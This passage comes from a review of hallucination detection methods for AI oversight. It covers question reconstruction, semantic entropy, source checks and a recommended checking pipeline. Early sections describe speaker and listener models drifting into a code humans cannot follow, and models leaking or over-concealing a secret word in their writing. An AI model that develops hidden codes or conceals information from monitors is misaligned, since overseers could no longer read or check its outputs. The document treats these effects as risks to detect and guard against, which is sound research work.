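Even so, a speaker that only chooses among existing sentences can still develop a code. In another experiment, the speaker could use only captions that people had written for the target image. When training changed only how it chose captions, the listener picked the right image 88 percent of the time and people did so 92 percent of the time. When training also changed how both models processed images, the listener's success rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88. In one case, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. People could only guess, but the listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues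 suggest that the models may have come to use the sentence for something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker image.

They call this pragmatic drift, to distinguish it from bad grammar (structural drift) and from words that no longer match the image (semantic drift). Checks for fluency or truth would not detect it, since every caption was written by a person looking at the right image. It was evident because the trained listener did better than people.

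### Does a fixed reconstructor prevent this?

A fixed reconstructor can't learn new meanings, so it can't shift its use of words along with the model being trained. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions. People then understood three of the four better. For the caption writer with a drift penalty, people's success rose from 69 to 75 percent, still slightly below the 78 percent for ordinary captions without any training.

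The speakers still learned to suit their listener. One that chose among captions succeeded 93 percent of the time with the fixed listener and 86 percent of the time with people. Another, which used the noisy channel score, showed almost no gap, at 88 and 87 percent. A fixed listener may respond to particular words in ways that people don't, and training can teach a speaker to use those words even though the listener never changes.

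Some current methods still change both directions at once. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a single model to translate a sentence and translate it back, so training it on the return translation also changes the first one. The reward measures how many short sequences of characters and words the result shares with the original. A word left untranslated can therefore get full credit after the round trip, as it did with older statistical systems that copied unknown words.

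A fixed reconstructor may also pick up signals that nobody trained the model to send. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave language models a secret word and had them write about something else. The secret often affected the writing anyway. In a report on an unrelated topic, for example, phrases such as "running out of money" and "sufficient capital" gave away the theme of the secret. This leakage appeared in models with 12 billion or more parameters but not in those with 3 or 8 billion.

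An answering model always has the question in its prompt, so the question could influence an irrelevant answer in the same way, and training on reconstruction would strengthen the effect. Instructions do not reliably prevent this. When the models were told to avoid any theme or wording connected with the secret, most avoided it so thoroughly that a guesser did worse than chance. A guesser that accounted for the avoidance could recover part of the signal.

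## What does it add to other checks, and how should it be set up?

Question reconstruction tests whether an answer fits its question, which most other methods for detecting false answers don't do. It reveals little about whether the facts are right, so an overseer also needs a check for factual errors, such as a wrong closing time.

### Four alternatives

| Check | What it needs | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
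|---|---|---|---|
| Question reconstruction | The question, the answer and a reconstructor | A few short generations per answer | False details that leave the question recognisable |
| Agreement among repeated samples | More answers from the same model | Often 5 to 20 extra answers | Mistakes that the model repeats every time |
| Follow-up questions on single facts | A model that can answer them | About one question per fact | False facts that the model states consistently |
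| Comparison with sources | Documents that cover the claim | Searching and reading for each claim | Errors on which the search finds poor evidence |
| Classifier reading internal states | A model's activations and labelled examples | Expensive labels, then very little per answer | Errors unlike those in its training data |

Semantic entropy is one way to measure agreement among repeated samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model each question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. The entropy is zero if all ten answers fall into one group and rises as they spread over more groups. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. The method's AUC averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and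 tasks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 15 more times and separated the errors that never changed from those that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the constant ones, no better than guessing. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many constant ones.

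A related problem with long answers is that once a model has written something false, it often continues confidently from there. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for invented claims that directly followed another invention than for the first in a run. The later inventions were also almost four times as common.

Farquhar and colleagues use question reconstruction as one step in their method for checking paragraph-length texts. They split a biography into claims, have a model write questions that each claim might answer, and then sample three new answers to each question. The method compares the answers, whereas an ordinary reconstruction check compares the questions. If the claim were "The Mill Street pharmacy closes at six on Saturdays", the model would be asked when the pharmacy closes on Saturdays. If its new answers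 gave different times, "six" would look suspicious.

Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, present ConFactCheck, a faster method of this kind. A program picks out the names, dates and numbers in an answer, and a small model writes a question about each. A language model answers these questions, and another compares the results with the original text. In their example, an answer says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When the model answers the follow-up question, it gives 1978, 1986 and 2022, which exposes the wrong date. A reconstructor would very likely recover the original question from this answer, so a reconstruction check would miss the error.

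With Llama-3.1-8B, ConFactCheck averaged 3.8 model calls and 9.5 seconds per answer, compared with 20 samples and 13.4 seconds for the most accurate version of SelfCheckGPT. In six comparisons on question answering, it beat SelfCheckGPT three times, lost twice and tied once. It did worse on biographies. It uses the probabilities of the words in the new answers, which some commercial systems don't provide.

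Checking claims against sources can catch errors that every model shares, if the right document is available. On claims from research reports, the checking agent in *DeepFact* (2026) was 83.4 percent accurate, while the best traditional fact-checking system reached 58.5 percent. Another agent in the same test cost 18 to 28 cents per claim.

Poor evidence can make a model's fact-checking less accurate than no evidence at all. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 claims. The model was right 87.3 percent of the time with the correct evidence and 81.0 percent with no evidence, but only 38.1 percent with the results of a simple keyword search.

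Classifiers that read a model's internal states take little compute to run, but labeling their training data takes a lot of work. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates and citations in about 25,000 answers. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, their best classifier had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. It caught 72 percent of the invented items, with false alarms on 10 percent of the real ones. A classifier attached to one model also worked on text by another, usually with an AUC 0.02 to 0.04 lower. An overseer could therefore check a commercial system's answers with a classifier attached to an open model.

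These results may not carry over to other tasks. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors. On one set of freely written answers, two classifiers trained on labelled internal states reached an AUC of 0.91, while the methods that used no labels stayed close to chance. On another set, where models answered from retrieved documents, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

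A detector's score can depend as much on how the benchmark marks answers as on the detector itself. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the AUC of a simple confidence measure fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on one dataset when a language model, rather than a program that measured word overlap, judged correctness. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium* against comparing scores from benchmarks that define and measure hallucination differently. When Deng and colleagues ran several detectors on the same answers, reconstruction did slightly better than semantic entropy, and a classifier trained on internal states beat both.

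### When a second check helps

Adding a check helps if it catches false answers that the existing one accepts. Suppose that two checks wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false answers, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

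If two checks each miss 20 percent of false answers and their errors are independent, 4 percent of false answers get past both. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between pairs of models judging the same claims, 8 percent get past both. With a correlation of 1, the second check catches nothing new.

Reconstruction and repeated sampling should have partly independent errors. If a model always names Sydney as Australia's capital, its samples all agree, but a reconstructor that sees only "Sydney" may infer a question about the largest city. Yehuda and colleagues found cases where repeated samples agreed on a wrong answer. A model that invents the pharmacy's closing time may give a different time in every sample, even though each answer leads back to the same question. Neither check catches the error if the model makes the same false association in both directions.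 No published work seems to have measured the correlation between the two checks.

Combining different kinds of evidence has improved detection elsewhere. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUC of 0.595, and a detector that combined it with 30 other features reached 0.825. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that almost every additional type of detector improved the combined result.

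Giving several models the same job has been less successful. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tried three combinations of model judges, and none beat the best single judge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, and the best model was right 90.5 percent of the time. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to agree if they are more accurate models.

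Another model helps mainly when it knows the answer. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one error. This seems to contradict the law benchmark's 87 percent, but that figure covers only models that failed, while the 9.6 percent includes questions that Llama got right.

Overseers can find some of the errors that models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a statement and its opposite in separate prompts. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three datasets, between 8 and 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and these contradictions alone proved error rates of at least 2 to 11 percent. Question reconstruction would constantly accept both statements on such a test, because "The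 pharmacy closes at one on Saturdays" and "The pharmacy doesn't close at one on Saturdays" both lead back to a question about closing times.

### Why most flagged answers can be true

How useful a warning is depends on how common false answers are. Suppose a detector is right 80 percent of the time on both true and false answers, and 50 of 1,000 answers are false. It flags 40 of the false answers and 190 of the 950 true ones, so only 40 of its 230 flags, or 17 percent, are right. If half the answers are false, the same detector flags 400 false answers and 100 true ones, and 80 percent of its flags are right.

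Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of true and false answers, which can make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent when summarising documents. At those rates, between 22 and 49 percent of the detector's flags would be right. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) found that small models' rate of false answers varied 37-fold between subjects. A threshold that works for one subject may therefore produce mostly false alarms in another.

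Requiring two such detectors to agree before flagging an answer reduces false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 answers are false and the detectors' errors are independent, the two would jointly flag 32 false answers and 38 true ones, so 46 percent of the flags would be right. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25 on both true and false answers, they would jointly flag 34 false answers and 76 true ones, so 31 percent of the flags would be right. The pair would miss 18 false answers in the first case and 16 in the second, compared with 10 for one detector.

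### A recommended set-up

The label after each step shows whether researchers have tested the step in question reconstruction, only in related methods, or not at all. Recommendations for untested steps are inferred from other evidence.

1. Set aside honest abstentions (inferred). Do this before scoring, because an honest "I don't know" would otherwise get a low score. Published detector scores are a poor guide to the effect of this step, because some benchmarks treat abstentions as errors. *The Illusion of Progress*, for example, counts refusals as hallucinations.

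2. Strip restated wording (tested in related methods). Delete sentences that merely repeat the question, but keep enough of the answer to identify its subject. Masking names improved the training of search agents, although nobody seems to have compared finished answers with and without this step. To see whether leakage remains, score the same answers by their plain word overlap with the question. If that separates true answers from false ones almost as well, the reconstructor is adding little. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a similar control and found that a program comparing only the wording of answers reached an AUC of 0.98 on one popular benchmark.

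3. Use a capable reconstructor from another model family (partly tested). Another family may not share the answering model's false associations, but the benefit is small. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, it rose slightly. In tests by Yehuda and colleagues, GPT-3 was a better reconstructor for its own answers about films (an AUC of 0.82) than either Llama-2 model (0.75 and 0.79). Ability therefore matters more than family. The reconstructor should also stay fixed if the answering model trains on its scores.

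4. Sample several questions (tested). One reconstruction may miss the real question by chance. When GPT-3 reconstructed the questions for its own film answers at a constant temperature, three attempts gave about three quarters of the improvement that five did. Averaging the similarity scores usually worked better than keeping the highest one. If a capable second reconstructor is available, adding it is probably a better use of money than many more attempts with the first.

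5. Compare the real question with close decoys (inferred). For the pharmacy, these might ask about Sunday hours, weekday hours or the address. The reconstructor estimates how probable each question is given the answer, and the overseer flags the answer if a decoy wins. A reply about weekday hours would then fail. The decoys should include questions that a likely wrong answer would fit, such as the largest city for a question about the capital. If the reconstructor chooses from a list instead, the overseer should shuffle the options, since models can favour certain positions.

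6. Alter single facts before relying on the scores (tested in related methods). Take answers known to be correct, change one detail in each, and see whether the score falls. Kinds of detail that leave the score unchanged need another check. Obeso and colleagues tested their web-based labelling in a similar way. It caught 729 of 904 errors that they had inserted, but also flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged items. The overseer should also confirm that low scores indicate errors in the first place. In Cherif's tests on small models, three of six detectors rated true answers as more suspicious than false ones.

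7. Send low scores to a source check (inferred). A low score can mean that the answer is false, irrelevant or merely ambiguous, and a source check can help to tell these apart. In the example with 5 percent false answers, checking only the 230 flagged answers at 18 cents each would cost about $41, compared with $180 for all 1,000. *EAVer* (2026) supports this kind of selection. Its fact-checking model searched only when it was unsure of a claim, and needed 3.1 searches per text, compared with 15.6 for the next most economical system. More searching doesn't always help either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites a study in which the accuracy of search agents stopped improving after about three searches.

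The overseer should also send a random sample of high-scoring answers to the source check. In the example, 10 of the 770 answers that passed are false, so a sample of 100 would contain one or two of them. Finding many more false answers would show that the answers contain many errors that reconstruction cannot detect. Important details that failed the test in step 6, such as the pharmacy's closing time, need a source check regardless of the answer's score.
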